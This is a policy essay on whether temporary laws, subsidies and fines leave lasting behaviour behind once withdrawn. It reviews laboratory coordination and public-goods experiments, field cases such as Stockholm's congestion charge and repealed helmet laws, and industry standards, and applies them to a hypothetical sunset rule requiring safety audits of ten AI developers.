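Neither experiment removed its intervention. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, the confederates stayed until the end, and in the other, the preference for green was permanent. Both show that a limited push can move a whole group to another equilibrium, which a temporary measure has to do first, but they don't test whether the group stays there after the push ends.

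### When a choice becomes a badge

*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, tested an intervention closer to a subsidy. The experiment ran online around the 2020 US presidential election, with groups of only Republicans or only Democrats. Participants met in random pairs, chose between two options, and earned more if their choices matched. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random sample of its members so that the other option paid them more whatever their partners did.

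Groups that chose between the symbols @ and # took a while to agree on a norm but changed quickly after the intervention. Participants whose payoffs had not changed followed those whose payoffs had. On a scale where 0 means the new option became only as common as the intervention and 1 means everyone adopted it, the average result was 0.69.

In the other groups, one option showed a triumphant Trump and the other a triumphant Biden. The pictures did not affect anyone's pay. Every Republican group quickly settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. After the intervention, some participants took the money and switched, others refused, and the groups remained divided. The average on the same scale was slightly negative but not statistically different from zero.

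Ehret and colleagues designed the version with symbols to be as favourable to change as possible. They point out that people outside the laboratory rarely act only from a wish to coordinate, so experiments with neutral options probably make change look too easy. Centola and colleagues had expected less difficulty, because in their simulations a bias towards the old convention only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to change it. But their simulated people all had the same mild bias, while the partisan labels seem to have given some participants a reason not to switch for the money offered.

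AI companies or their supporters could likewise come to see audits as the mark of one political side. A subsidy might then persuade some developers to join and make others more determined to refuse. The developers could stay split even if all ten would profit from joining. A measure that both sides help to write might avoid this, though the experiment did not test that.

### When the threat of punishment ends

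Economists use public-goods games to study the prisoner's dilemma that arises when everyone shares the benefit of each audit. In a standard version, established by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in 2000, group members can pay to reduce the earnings of people who contribute too little. Later experimenters added a second stage in which members could no longer do this.

In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) had 200 students in Strasbourg play 30 rounds of a game in fixed groups of four. Each student began every round with 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4.

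For the first 15 rounds, members of some groups could respond to each other's contributions. Depending on the group, they could fine each other, reward each other with money, or send points of approval or disapproval that did not affect earnings. Everyone knew from the start that this would end after round 15. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for three of these treatments and for groups that never had an incentive.

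| Incentive in rounds 1–15 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–25 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Fines | 14.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Disapproval only | 11.4 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Money rewards | 13.6 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

Contributions fell as soon as the incentives ended, but not to the level of the groups without incentives. In the last ten rounds, the groups that had used fines contributed 5.4 tokens more than those groups, down from 9.2 more before the fines ended. For the groups that had used disapproval, the difference soon became statistically insignificant.

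In the two money treatments, contributions had fallen by the last five rounds by about half in the groups that had used fines and by about two-thirds in those that had used rewards. These averages don't support Lefebvre and Stenger's conclusion that rewards last better than sanctions, which they based partly on the finding that people who had received many rewards contributed more afterwards.

Some people may have kept contributing because they dislike earning more than others, as in a model that Lefebvre and Stenger discuss. Someone who contributes one token less than the rest gains 0.6 and ends up one token ahead of each of them. If all four members dislike being ahead enough to offset that gain, each does best by matching the others, and any shared level of contribution is an equilibrium. If even one member's dislike is weaker than that, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute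 nothing.

Moral motives can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, but only if everyone in the group has them. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of caring enough, the chance that every member does is 66 percent in a group of four and only 35 percent in a group of ten. Relying on conscience to sustain audits is therefore risky if even one company in the industry is indifferent.

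Bruttel and Friehe found much less persistence. Their 164 participants could punish one another in all 20 rounds. For the first ten rounds, some groups had a higher return on contributions and others could punish more cheaply. The higher return raised contributions while it was in place, but the effect lasted only two rounds after it was removed. Cheaper punishment had no significant effect in either half of the experiment.

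In a later article on an experiment with the same structure, Bruttel and Friehe (2014) report that cooperation eventually tended to fall below the control group's level. They see this as a possible sign that temporary incentives can backfire, as crowding out would predict. In Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment, cooperation never fell below the control group's level. One difference is that Bruttel and Friehe's control group could still use punishment and contributed about half of its tokens, so it was harder to beat.

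These results complicate the idea that developers' behavior after a law expires shows which game they are playing. If everyone shares the benefit of audits, an observer might find that most developers still had them a year after the law expired and conclude that the norm was self-sustaining, when audits might in fact be slowly becoming less common. Regulators would need to follow the trend for several years, ideally comparing it with the trend among developers the law had never covered.

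### From laboratory groups to AI companies

Brandts and Cooper's game may resemble AI safety more than its office setting suggests. Suppose an accident at one developer turns the public against all of them, so that the industry is only as trusted as its least careful member. Each of the ten developers gets a benefit of 10 if all have audits and nothing otherwise. If the other nine have audits, a developer earns 4 after paying for its own audit and 0 if it drops it, so universal auditing is an equilibrium even though everyone shares the benefit.

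The norm is very fragile. A single lapse removes the benefit for everybody, and if each of ten developers has a 10 percent chance of lapsing each year, all ten comply in only 35 percent of years. After a lapse, the norm depends on whether the others keep complying until the one that lapsed complies again, which two of six laboratory firms managed.

Waiting for a colleague to raise effort again cost those students little. An employee who kept effort at 40 while a colleague dropped to 0 gave up 200 points in that round, worth 40 cents. An AI company that keeps a costly safety practice while a rival ships without it could lose customers permanently. Companies might also calculate more carefully than students do, and managers who must justify every expense may be less willing to wait for a competitor to resume the practice.

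After each round of Brandts and Cooper's experiment, employees saw a list of every effort level in their firm without names, so they could easily tell how many colleagues were cooperating but not which ones. Brandts and Cooper report that in a related experiment, showing employees only the lowest level made a recovery much less likely after the bonus rose. AI developers would be in a similar position if they knew that someone in the industry had skipped an audit but not how many others still had one. With public audit records for each company, developers that kept having audits would be more likely to be noticed.

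In other respects, the conditions for cooperation were worse in the laboratory than in the industry. Participants could not talk, sign contracts or explain a lapse, and they didn't know who else was in their group. The heads of ten AI companies can do all of these things, within the limits of competition law. They also have reputations that outlast any one agreement. But the laboratory groups never faced a new entrant, an unexpected rise in costs or a member with several times the resources of the rest, each of which can weaken a norm.

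Timing is another difference. Brandts and Cooper announced each bonus only when it took effect, and Hamman and colleagues gave instructions for later rounds only after the experiment had begun, so participants had no reason to plan for the end of the incentive. A sunset clause gives developers a date to plan for. Lefebvre and Stenger did announce the end in advance, and some cooperation outlasted the incentive, but their participants had no set-up costs to avoid. A closer test for AI policy would give groups a coordination problem, announce when the bonus will stop, and let them choose beforehand between a cheap temporary way of complying and an expensive lasting one.

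## What happened when real laws and subsidies were withdrawn?

Unlike the students in the laboratory, people affected by real laws have set-up costs to recover, habits to change and new competitors to face. But governments rarely choose at random where to withdraw a law, so it is harder to tell what effect the withdrawal had. Much of the new behaviour continued for years after some withdrawals, but most of it disappeared within months after others. In one case, people behaved worse after a fine ended than they had before it began.

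### A smoking ban that lasted fifteen weeks

Ginsburg and colleagues found one city where a smoking ban turned out to be temporary, though they knew of none that had planned it that way. Champaign, Illinois, banned smoking in bars on January 31, 2007. Opponents of the ban won seats on the city council, which repealed it for bars on May 15.

Every bar had allowed smoking before the ban. During the ban, observers found perfect compliance in 63 establishments, although officials were reluctant to impose even the small fines available. After the repeal, 30 of the 50 bars observed allowed smoking again and the other 20 stayed smoke-free.

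The main difficulty is that a statewide smoking ban was coming. The Illinois House passed it two weeks before Champaign's repeal, and it took effect on January 1, 2008. Owners who brought back their ashtrays and ventilation might use them for only seven and a half months, and some gave this as their reason for staying smoke-free. Others said the state ban didn't matter to them. They had found that cleaning cost less or that they preferred the air, and one admitted he had only pretended to oppose the ban to keep his customers. Without a similar city that repealed its ban and had no state ban coming, nobody can say how many of the 20 bars would have stayed smoke-free if Illinois had not acted.

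Ginsburg and colleagues speculate that having some bars with smoking and some without was closer to what customers wanted than smoking in every bar. In 15 of the bars that went back to smoking, they counted an average of 29.8 customers before the ban, 24.8 during it and 44.7 after the repeal. The share of customers who smoked rose from 31 percent before the ban to 38 percent after the repeal. Smokers may have moved to the bars that allowed smoking, leaving the others to non-smokers. But the samples are too small for statistical significance, and bars may be busier in summer.

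If customers simply sorted themselves in this way, a smoke-free bar should have been profitable before the ban, since the first one would have had the non-smokers to itself. Perhaps owners learned this only from the ban. Or perhaps non-smokers who visit several bars a night stay out longer only if several are smoke-free, so each owner's choice would depend on what the others did. One owner's behaviour fits the second explanation. During the ban he said he would allow smoking again because "all bars would", but after it ended many bars stayed smoke-free, including his.

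### Traffic in Stockholm and electricity in Brazil

In a trial from January 3 to July 31, 2006, Stockholm charged drivers €1 to €2 each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday. The city brought the charge back permanently in August 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) compares each month's traffic with that of the same month in 2005. The table averages the paper's monthly figures.

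| Period | Charge in force | Traffic compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2006 | Yes | −21% |
| August–December 2006 | No | −8% |
| January–May 2007 | No | −9% |
| August–December 2007 | Yes | −19% |

About two-fifths of the reduction therefore remained for most of a year without the charge. Stockholm had also expanded public transport for the trial, but that probably doesn't explain why traffic stayed lower. The extra service ran from August 2005 to December 2006, so it covered both autumns in the comparison and neither spring. Börjesson and colleagues also consider fuel prices, which changed too little to explain the remaining reduction. They are less sure of its size, because roadworks and faulty equipment made the traffic counts for this period unreliable.

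They suggest two explanations. Some drivers may have tried the bus or another route to avoid the charge and found they preferred it. Others may have bought something, such as a motorcycle, and kept using it. Expectations about the law could also have affected what drivers did, as in Champaign. In September 2006, 52 percent of the city's voters approved the charge, so drivers had reason to think it would return.

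Ginsburg and colleagues conclude from the same episode that there was no second equilibrium, since traffic rose almost to its old level. The remaining gap is consistent with that conclusion. Part of the change lasted even though driving is the opposite of a coordination problem. When other people stop driving, the roads get faster, so each driver has less reason to stay off them.

The trial had a larger effect on public opinion. Opposition was as high as 75 percent when the charge began, but by 2011 support had reached 70 percent. Stockholm voters accepted a permanent charge, and in 2011 traffic was still about 20 percent below its 2005 level. A temporary rule for AI developers could succeed in the same way, by showing people that they can live with a permanent one.

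Brazil had a similar experience with electricity in 2001, when a drought left the country short of hydroelectric power. The government set limits on household use, with penalties for exceeding them. Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimate that the nine-month programme cut residential use by 23 percent and that half of this reduction persisted for at least 12 years. Hysteresis means that an effect persists after its cause is removed.

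An estimate over 12 years depends heavily on how much electricity the same households would have used without the programme. But if the estimate is even roughly right, this is the longest-lasting effect of a short measure among these cases. Mutual expectations probably don't explain it, because a family that has learned to do without a second freezer, or has bought more efficient lamps, saves money on its own bill whatever the neighbours do.

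### Employers that kept their new hiring methods

The best comparison is Executive Order 11246, which applied to companies that sold to the US government. President Lyndon Johnson signed it in 1965, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required contractors to try to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Larger contractors also had to write a plan with goals and a timetable for each workplace. These duties ended when a company lost its last contract, so for that company the rule was a temporary law.

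*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) uses reports that employers filed between 1978 and 2004 to compare about 36,000 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped with workplaces that never had a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at the future contractors was not rising relative to the other workplaces. It rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first five years under the rule, from about 14 percent, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract.

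Miller gives several reasons to doubt that former contractors continued because they hoped to win new contracts. A workplace's racial composition did not predict whether its firm would get a first contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never had one. The gains also lasted just as well at former contractors that never won another contract.

Miller's preferred explanation is that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants. They could train recruiters, develop job tests or build relationships with schools and employment agencies, all of which would remain useful without the rule. He can't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers, or existing Black employees making a workplace more attractive to Black applicants.

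Staff turnover would also delay some of the gain. If a company makes one lasting change in whom it hires and replaces a tenth of its staff each year, its workforce keeps changing for many years, but the gain in the second five years is only about 59 percent as large as in the first five. Equal gains in the two periods suggest that companies kept improving their hiring after the rule stopped applying to them.

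Miller concludes that the racial composition of a workforce can have more than one equilibrium, meaning that a single employer can settle into either of two ways of hiring. This finding doesn't imply that employers were waiting for one another. A change in what the whole industry expected cannot easily explain the result, because companies gained and lost contracts at different times and many of their competitors never had one.

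Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Miller reports that a 2016 study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus implied an immediate rise of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within about four years of a firm becoming a contractor. He argues that such studies understate the effect because they compare current contractors with a group that includes former ones, whose hiring the rule has already changed. That objection is harder to make against *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper that applies an approach based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014. It finds that the rule had no effect on hiring for any minority group, and that random audits of contractors had no effect either.

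Weak enforcement may be the reason, according to the working paper. Miller reports that officials reviewed only about 1 percent of the workplaces under the rule in 2004, and that by 2001 the government had barred just 43 companies from contracts for violating it. A rule for AI developers that is equally easy to ignore won't lead them to invest in anything that could outlast it.

### Helmet laws that left little behind

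In 1967 the US government began requiring states to have motorcycle-helmet laws to receive their full federal highway funding. By 1975, 47 states required every rider to wear a helmet. Congress removed the funding condition that year, and by 1978 half of the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

Helmet use fell after Arkansas and Texas freed most adult motorcycle riders from the legal duty to wear helmets in 1997. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that observers saw 97 percent of riders wearing helmets in both states under the old laws. By May 1998, the figure was 52 percent in Arkansas and 66 percent in Texas.

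Texas provides unusually good evidence because it has changed its helmet law repeatedly. All riders had to wear helmets from 1968 to 1977 and again from 1989 to 1997, but in the years between, only those under 18 did. Preusser and colleagues looked at riders who died between 1975 and 1998. Among those who died in Julys when the law covered everyone, 79 percent had worn a helmet, compared with 19 percent in the other Julys. Because helmets save lives, these figures understate how many riders wore one, but they show that use rose and fell with the law.

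A longer-lasting law did no better. Nebraska required motorcyclists to wear helmets from January 1989 until January 2024, according to a chart from the state's transport department, *Nebraska Motorcycle Fatalities 2014–2023* (2024). Among 467 patients treated at five trauma centres after motorcycle crashes, helmet use fell from 84 percent before the requirement ended to 20 percent afterwards. People who crash may differ from other riders, but 35 years under the law clearly did not make wearing a helmet a habit for most of these patients.

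About half of all riders wear a helmet without a law. That is not much of a lasting effect, because it is roughly the rate one would expect in a state that had never had a helmet law. A government review cited by Preusser and colleagues found that laws covering all riders nearly double helmet use compared with no law or a law for young riders only. *Motorcycle Helmet Use and Crash Trends 10 Years After Florida's Helmet Law Change in 2000* reports that use in Florida also stayed near half, at 47 percent in 2002 and 54 percent in 2010.

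Florida also shows how official compliance can mislead. In 1998, two years before the repeal, nearly every rider wore something on their head, but an estimated 35 percent wore headgear that did not meet the federal safety standard (Ulmer and Northrup, 2005, *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*). By 2002 only 6 percent wore such headgear, and 47 percent wore nothing. Riders who had worn a useless helmet to satisfy the police had no reason to keep wearing it. Developers that buy a superficial audit to satisfy a law would have no reason to keep buying one after the law ends, so a regulator who only counts audits could badly overestimate how many will continue.

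The riders who stopped wearing helmets apparently thought the benefit to themselves didn't justify the discomfort, and other riders' choices had little effect on that judgment. Schelling's hockey players, by contrast, went without helmets only because the other players did.

Riders under 21 complicate this account. Texas still required them to wear helmets after 1997, yet helmet use among injured riders in this age group fell from 83 percent in the first eight months of that year to 64 percent in the same months of 1998. They may have copied older riders. Ulmer and Northrup attribute such declines to the difficulty of enforcing a law that covers only some riders, since police can't easily see a rider's age or insurance. A regulator that exempted three of ten AI developers from an audit rule would not have trouble telling which seven the rule still covered.

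These results also count against a proposal by Ginsburg and colleagues to phase out seat-belt laws that have existed for some time. They expect most drivers to keep buckling up out of habit. Many American legislators have withdrawn helmet laws, and the habit of wearing helmets did not last. Ginsburg and colleagues may still be right about seat belts, which many people no longer notice.

In 2002, after Florida repealed its universal helmet law, 301 motorcyclists died in the state, which Ulmer and Northrup calculate was 59 more than the growth in registered motorcycles would explain. Alcohol, speed and the changing age of riders may account for some of the additional deaths, though Georgia, which kept its law, had no significant rise after Florida's repeal. Letting a safety law lapse to see whether people still need it is reasonable for a ban on smoking in bars, but much harder to justify where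 failure could kill many people before the legislature can act.

Suspending enforcement can have a similar effect even if the law stays in place. In March 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would generally not penalise companies for missing routine pollution monitoring and reporting if COVID-19 was the cause. The policy ended that August. The economists Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson later found that air pollution rose in counties with many industrial sites compared with counties that had few. The pandemic also affected counties differently in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one for Texas. But companies have a clear incentive to skip monitoring, because they pay for it while the people living nearby get most of the benefit.

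### A fine that made parents later

In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those six centres and did not rise at the four without a fine. After twelve weeks the centres removed the fine, but lateness stayed at its new level for the remaining four weeks of the study.

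The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or fine weakens a moral or social motive, and the motive may stay weak after the payment or fine ends. Parents who came late had been imposing on a teacher. Once the fine was introduced, they were buying extra child care at a low price, and many still saw it as a service, now free, after the fine was removed.

Alternatively, parents may have feared that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as losing their child's place, until they learned from the fine that the penalty was only 10 shekels. They would still have known this after the fine was removed. The study can't fully separate the two explanations, but under either one, a fine too small to deter people can do lasting damage.

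The ten developers could have the same problem. Suppose everyone shares the benefit of each audit, so that a developer loses 5 by having one, while an unaudited developer loses 5.5 through disapproval from researchers and customers. All ten then have audits without any law. If the government introduces a fine of 2 and this reduces the loss from disapproval to 2, a developer loses 4 by skipping the audit, which is less than the 5 it loses by having one, so all ten stop.

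A larger fine would hide the damage until the law expired. With a fine of 7 and disapproval worth 2, skipping an audit carries a total penalty of 9, so every developer complies and the law seems to work. When the law expires, only the disapproval remains, and developers stop doing audits that they would have continued if the government had never acted.

Crowding out would do less harm in the original version of the example, where only audited developers benefit. If it permanently reduced the benefit from 10 to 8, an audit would still be worth 2 to each developer when all ten were audited. But the norm could then end after three lapses instead of four.

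In *Interventions with sticky social norms*, Dutta, Levine and Modica reach a similar result without assuming that fines change people's moral feelings. In their model, members of a group harm one another by overproducing something, and peer pressure partly prevents this. Changing the group's norm takes effort. If it takes a lot, a tax on the harmful activity can increase that activity, and if it takes little, the group may instead get the tax repealed.

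Peer pressure takes effort, which helps explain how a tax could backfire. A group that sees the government taking over may decide that policing its own members is no longer worthwhile. If the tax prevents less harm than the policing did, harm increases. When the tax ends, the group has to rebuild the norm, and it may not want to make the effort.

Crowding out does not always happen. Stockholm's drivers did not drive more after the charge ended than before it began, and fewer of Champaign's bars allowed smoking after the repeal than before the ban. Neither the drivers nor the bar owners had been restraining themselves out of a sense of duty, so the charge and the ban had little sense of duty to weaken. Before fining AI developers for skipping a safety practice, a legislature should find out how many already follow it and why. If most follow it because they think it is right or because their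 peers expect it, a small fine is probably the worst choice.

### Habit and investment or mutual expectations?

Whether a measure left people with something they had lacked before mattered more than how long it lasted, which does little to explain these results. Nine months of rationing in Brazil had a much more lasting effect than 35 years of compulsory helmets in Nebraska. Miller's employers probably had better recruitment methods by the end, and some Stockholm drivers had found another way to travel. Most of Nebraska's riders, by contrast, already knew what a helmet was like and had not changed their minds.

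An investment or a discovery can keep a practice going even if nobody else follows it. A law requiring audits might lead an AI developer to build a testing team and organise its records, which would make the next audit cheap. The law might also lead the developer to discover that audits find expensive faults. If finding those faults saves it 7 a year and the audit costs 6, the developer will want an audit even without the law, whatever its competitors do.

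When mutual expectations sustain a safety practice, a developer continues it only because it expects at least six others to do so. But a practice could also persist because of habit, spending that a developer can't recover, or fear that the law will return, so persistence alone doesn't prove that there was a coordination problem.

What new companies do could help distinguish these explanations. In the earlier version with shared benefits, an audit returns 1 a year to the developer and costs 5.5 to set up and 0.5 a year after that. Developers that paid for the set-up under the law keep auditing after it ends, but a newcomer would need 11 years to recover its set-up costs, so it probably doesn't start. In the coordination version, a newcomer that sees ten audited competitors gains 4 from its first audit and joins at once. If companies that were never under the law adopt the practice, mutual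 expectations become a more likely explanation, unless the law has also made audits cheaper for everyone.

How developers respond when others stop auditing can also show why they audit. If several stop and the rest continue, each of the rest probably has its own reasons to audit, but if the rest soon stop too, their audits depended on one another. Among the field cases, the only hint of such dependence comes from Champaign, where one bar owner had planned to follow the other bars.

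A curfew in Laurel, Delaware, is closer to a case where only expectations matter. People gather at a certain place every evening partly because they expect to meet others there. In 2012 the mayor kept non-residents out of a housing complex at night for about six months, and complaints of criminal activity fell by almost 60 percent. Ginsburg and colleagues found no news of crime rising after the curfew ended, but they had no hard data either. The field evidence that behavior persists through investment and habit is therefore much better than the evidence that it persists through expectations, which the ten developers' norm depends on.

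A few lapses can undo a norm that rests on expectations, but not one that rests on investment. However, investment sustains a norm only at the companies that made it, and it loses its value over time. A recruiter's training may be useful for decades, but a test that a developer built for one generation of AI models may be useless for the next. Without the law, the developer would have to decide again whether a new test was worth the cost.

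## How did other industries adopt lasting standards?

Companies that exchange traffic or share a reputation have more reason to watch one another than Brazilian households or Nebraska's motorcyclists did. Industry standards are therefore more likely to include practices that last because everyone expects them to. Some standards needed an initial push and very little enforcement afterwards, while others worked only as long as somebody could punish those who ignored them.

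| Standard | What started it | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right in Sweden | A law and four years of preparation | The danger of driving on the other side |
| A common track gauge in the US South | An agreement within a railway cartel | Traffic from connecting railways |
| Separate ballast tanks on oil tankers | A treaty | Inspections in port |
| Electronic records in US hospitals | Federal payments | The records' usefulness, and lower payments for hospitals without them |
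| The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme | A trade association | Membership, at first without penalties |
| Inspections of nuclear plants by other operators | The Three Mile Island accident | A regulator, insurers and shared liability |
| Web crawlers' respect for robots.txt | An informal proposal | Search traffic that both sides wanted |

### Switching on a single day

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although all their neighbours drove on the right and more than 90 percent of Swedish drivers had cars built for right-hand traffic. Voters rejected switching to the right by 83 to 16 percent in 1955, but parliament approved the switch eight years later. According to *Sweden changes right hand driving*, accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden were rising faster than the number of vehicles crossing the border.

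Sweden spent four years preparing to switch to driving on the right, and the government paid most of the cost. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* describes a special commission, a large publicity campaign and 360,000 new signs. Bus companies needed more than 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and had to convert 8,000 old ones, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*. A rough estimate in *H Day a case study in coordinated change* puts the total cost at the equivalent of $250 million.

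At 4:50 a.m. on Sunday, September 3, 1967, all traffic in Sweden stopped for ten minutes, and then everyone drove on the right. People who had voted against the change didn't need to be persuaded to follow it, because a driver who kept left would have met oncoming cars. The law requiring drivers to keep right has never expired, but if it did, they would have the same reason to keep right.

Insurance claims fell by 40 percent at first because people drove more carefully. MoneyWeek reports that claims took two years to return to their old level, while the Adam Smith Institute says accidents did so within six weeks. The new convention lasted because each driver needed to match the others. Drivers had no such need to match each other's extra caution, which wore off as they got used to driving on the right.

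Switching was also expensive for each railway company in the US South. By the early 1880s, nearly all American railways outside the South had a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but most Southern ones had a gauge of 5 feet. Where the two networks met, workers had to lift each freight car with a steam hoist and change its wheel assemblies. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains that a railway in the interior would lose by converting alone, because its track would no longer match its neighbours'. A railway on the edge of the region would gain little, because the break in gauge would only move from one end of its line to the other.

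Most of the region's track belonged to members of a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association. The members decided in July 1885 to convert together, and in February 1886 they committed to a date. Starting on May 31, 1886, crews moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The share of Southern track compatible with the national standard rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

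Gross estimates that the gauge change cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million today. The Louisville & Nashville spent the equivalent of 37 percent of its net income that year. Another railway spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could recover the money in under 20 months.

Congress outlawed such cartels in 1890, and this one had dissolved by 1897, but the common gauge remained. This is the closest case here to the two-year audit law, because the practice outlasted the organisation that coordinated it. Mutual expectations were only part of the reason it lasted. A railway that returned to its old gauge would have had to pay for a second conversion and would also have lost traffic from its neighbours.

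The cartel also kept prices high, which helped its members recover the cost of the conversion. On the shorter routes that Gross studied, the share of freight travelling by rail all the way rose from 40 to 56 percent as traffic shifted from steamships. But freight rates did not fall, and he finds no sign that total shipments grew. He suggests that without the cartel, or mergers between railways, the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. That is plausible but hard to prove, since two large railways outside the cartel had already converted their lines in 1881 and 1885.

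AI developers that meet to agree on audits could also use the meetings to agree on prices or release dates. Competition authorities could reduce this risk by permitting agreements only on named safety practices and by asking for a record of what the companies discussed.

### Equipment that inspectors can see

Oil tankers were a harder problem, because shipowners gained nothing by polluting less, even when others did. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater for stability and wash out the rest, then pump the oily water into the sea. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) puts the loss at about 400 tons of oil on an average voyage, or 0.4 percent of the cargo. The world's tankers dumped a million tons or more each year.

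Governments first tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) recounts that agreements reached in 1926 and 1935 never came into force. A 1954 treaty did, but it had no effect, and amendments in 1962 and 1969 made little difference. Later rules allowed a tanker to discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on a voyage without cargo. A ship that would otherwise have dumped 400 tons could legally dump less than 7.

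Such a limit would have ended nearly all of this pollution if captains had obeyed it, but violations were hard to detect and punish. Aircraft or patrol ships had to catch a tanker in the act, or inspectors at an oil-loading port had to notice that its tanks were suspiciously clean. For some violations far from the coast, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute.

Rules that took effect in 1983 also required equipment. New large tankers needed separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never touched oil, and a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Most shipping countries objected. According to Mitchell, the separate tanks added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the oil could save $17,000 a voyage.

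*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) finds that compliance with the expensive rule was nevertheless much higher than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipowners strong reasons to cheat, so the difference probably came from the design of the rules.

An inspector in any port can check whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, and a country that finds a violation can detain the ship. Barrett's *Rethinking Climate Change Governance and Its Relationship to the World Trade System* lists the treaty requiring these tanks among those enforced by restricting trade, because it keeps ships that break the standards out of port. The owner also decides whether to comply only once, when ordering the ship, whereas a captain can break a discharge limit on every voyage.

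Rules about conduct at sea remained hard to enforce. GAO's *Marine Pollution* (2000) counts almost 2,400 confirmed cases from 1993 to 1998 in which foreign commercial ships illegally discharged oil, garbage or other harmful substances into US coastal waters. The figure covers every type of commercial ship, so it doesn't show how often tankers broke the rules.

The ballast-tank standard is easy to enforce, but it wouldn't last without enforcement. If every port stopped checking, existing tankers would keep their ballast tanks because the tanks are built into the ship. But the buyer of a new tanker could save $5 million by leaving them out, so the practice would gradually disappear as old ships were scrapped.

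Governments could use access to their markets to get AI developers to accept audits, as countries used access to ports to get ships fitted with ballast tanks. Suppose a developer earns 2 units in each of ten markets, and an audit costs 6 units. If four governments refuse unaudited models, the developer loses 8 units by skipping the audit. It is therefore better off having the audit, even if no competitor does and everyone shares the benefit. But the four governments must keep the rule in place and be willing to go without a model that their own companies may want.

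### When one large member moves first

A standard can sometimes spread because one large market adopts it. The United States was the first country to move to unleaded petrol, and *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) describes how this made the change cheap for other countries. American companies had already found a replacement for lead, and European and Japanese carmakers had redesigned their engines for the US market, so other countries only had to adapt their refineries. Italian petrol stations sold unleaded fuel to German tourists several years before Italy formally adopted it.

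Heal and Kunreuther define a tipping set as the smallest group whose switch makes everyone else switch. In one of their examples, ten countries, numbered 1 to 10, decide whether to join a treaty. Joining is worth 1 for each other country that has joined, and staying out is worth 0.91 times the country's number, from 0.91 for country 1 to 9.1 for country 10. If country 10 joins, country 1 prefers to follow, then country 2, and so on until all ten are in. No other country can bring in all the rest by joining alone.

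By their own figures, universal membership isn't the equilibrium they describe. When every country is a member, country 10 gets 9 but could get 9.1 by leaving. Its exit would lead country 9 to leave, then the others one by one. Changing the multiplier from 0.91 to 0.89 fixes the example, although the treaty would still collapse if country 10 left by mistake.

The developer best placed to start a safety norm may therefore also be the one most able to end it. This risk is smaller if the developer's first move makes it permanently cheaper for others to follow, as America's research on petrol and engines did.

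### Hospitals that bought records but did not always share them

A large US subsidy for electronic health records settled the problem of adoption but left a related one open. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals federal money for using such records, and payments began in 2011. MeriTalk's *Nearly all hospitals have electronic health records study finds* reports that 9.4 percent of general hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008, 12.2 percent in 2009 and 83.8 percent in 2015. Adoption rose by about 3 percentage points in the year before the programme and by an average of 12 a year from 2009 to 2015.

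ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), a brief from the federal health technology office, defines a basic electronic health record system by ten core functions, which is a modest standard. More hospitals had a government-certified system than a basic one. Fierce Healthcare's *ONC* puts the certified share at 71.9 percent in 2011 and 96 percent in 2015.

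Hospitals might have computerised anyway, but probably not as fast. In a 2017 article in *Health Affairs*, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. Yearly growth in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 points among the others.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped its incentive payments to most hospitals after 2016, but adoption didn't fall. The federal office reported that 96 percent of hospitals still had certified electronic records in 2021. It's hard to tell from this whether the practice could have survived by itself, because Medicare had begun in 2015 to pay less to hospitals without such records. Even without that penalty, though, few hospitals would return to paper after buying the software and training their staff.

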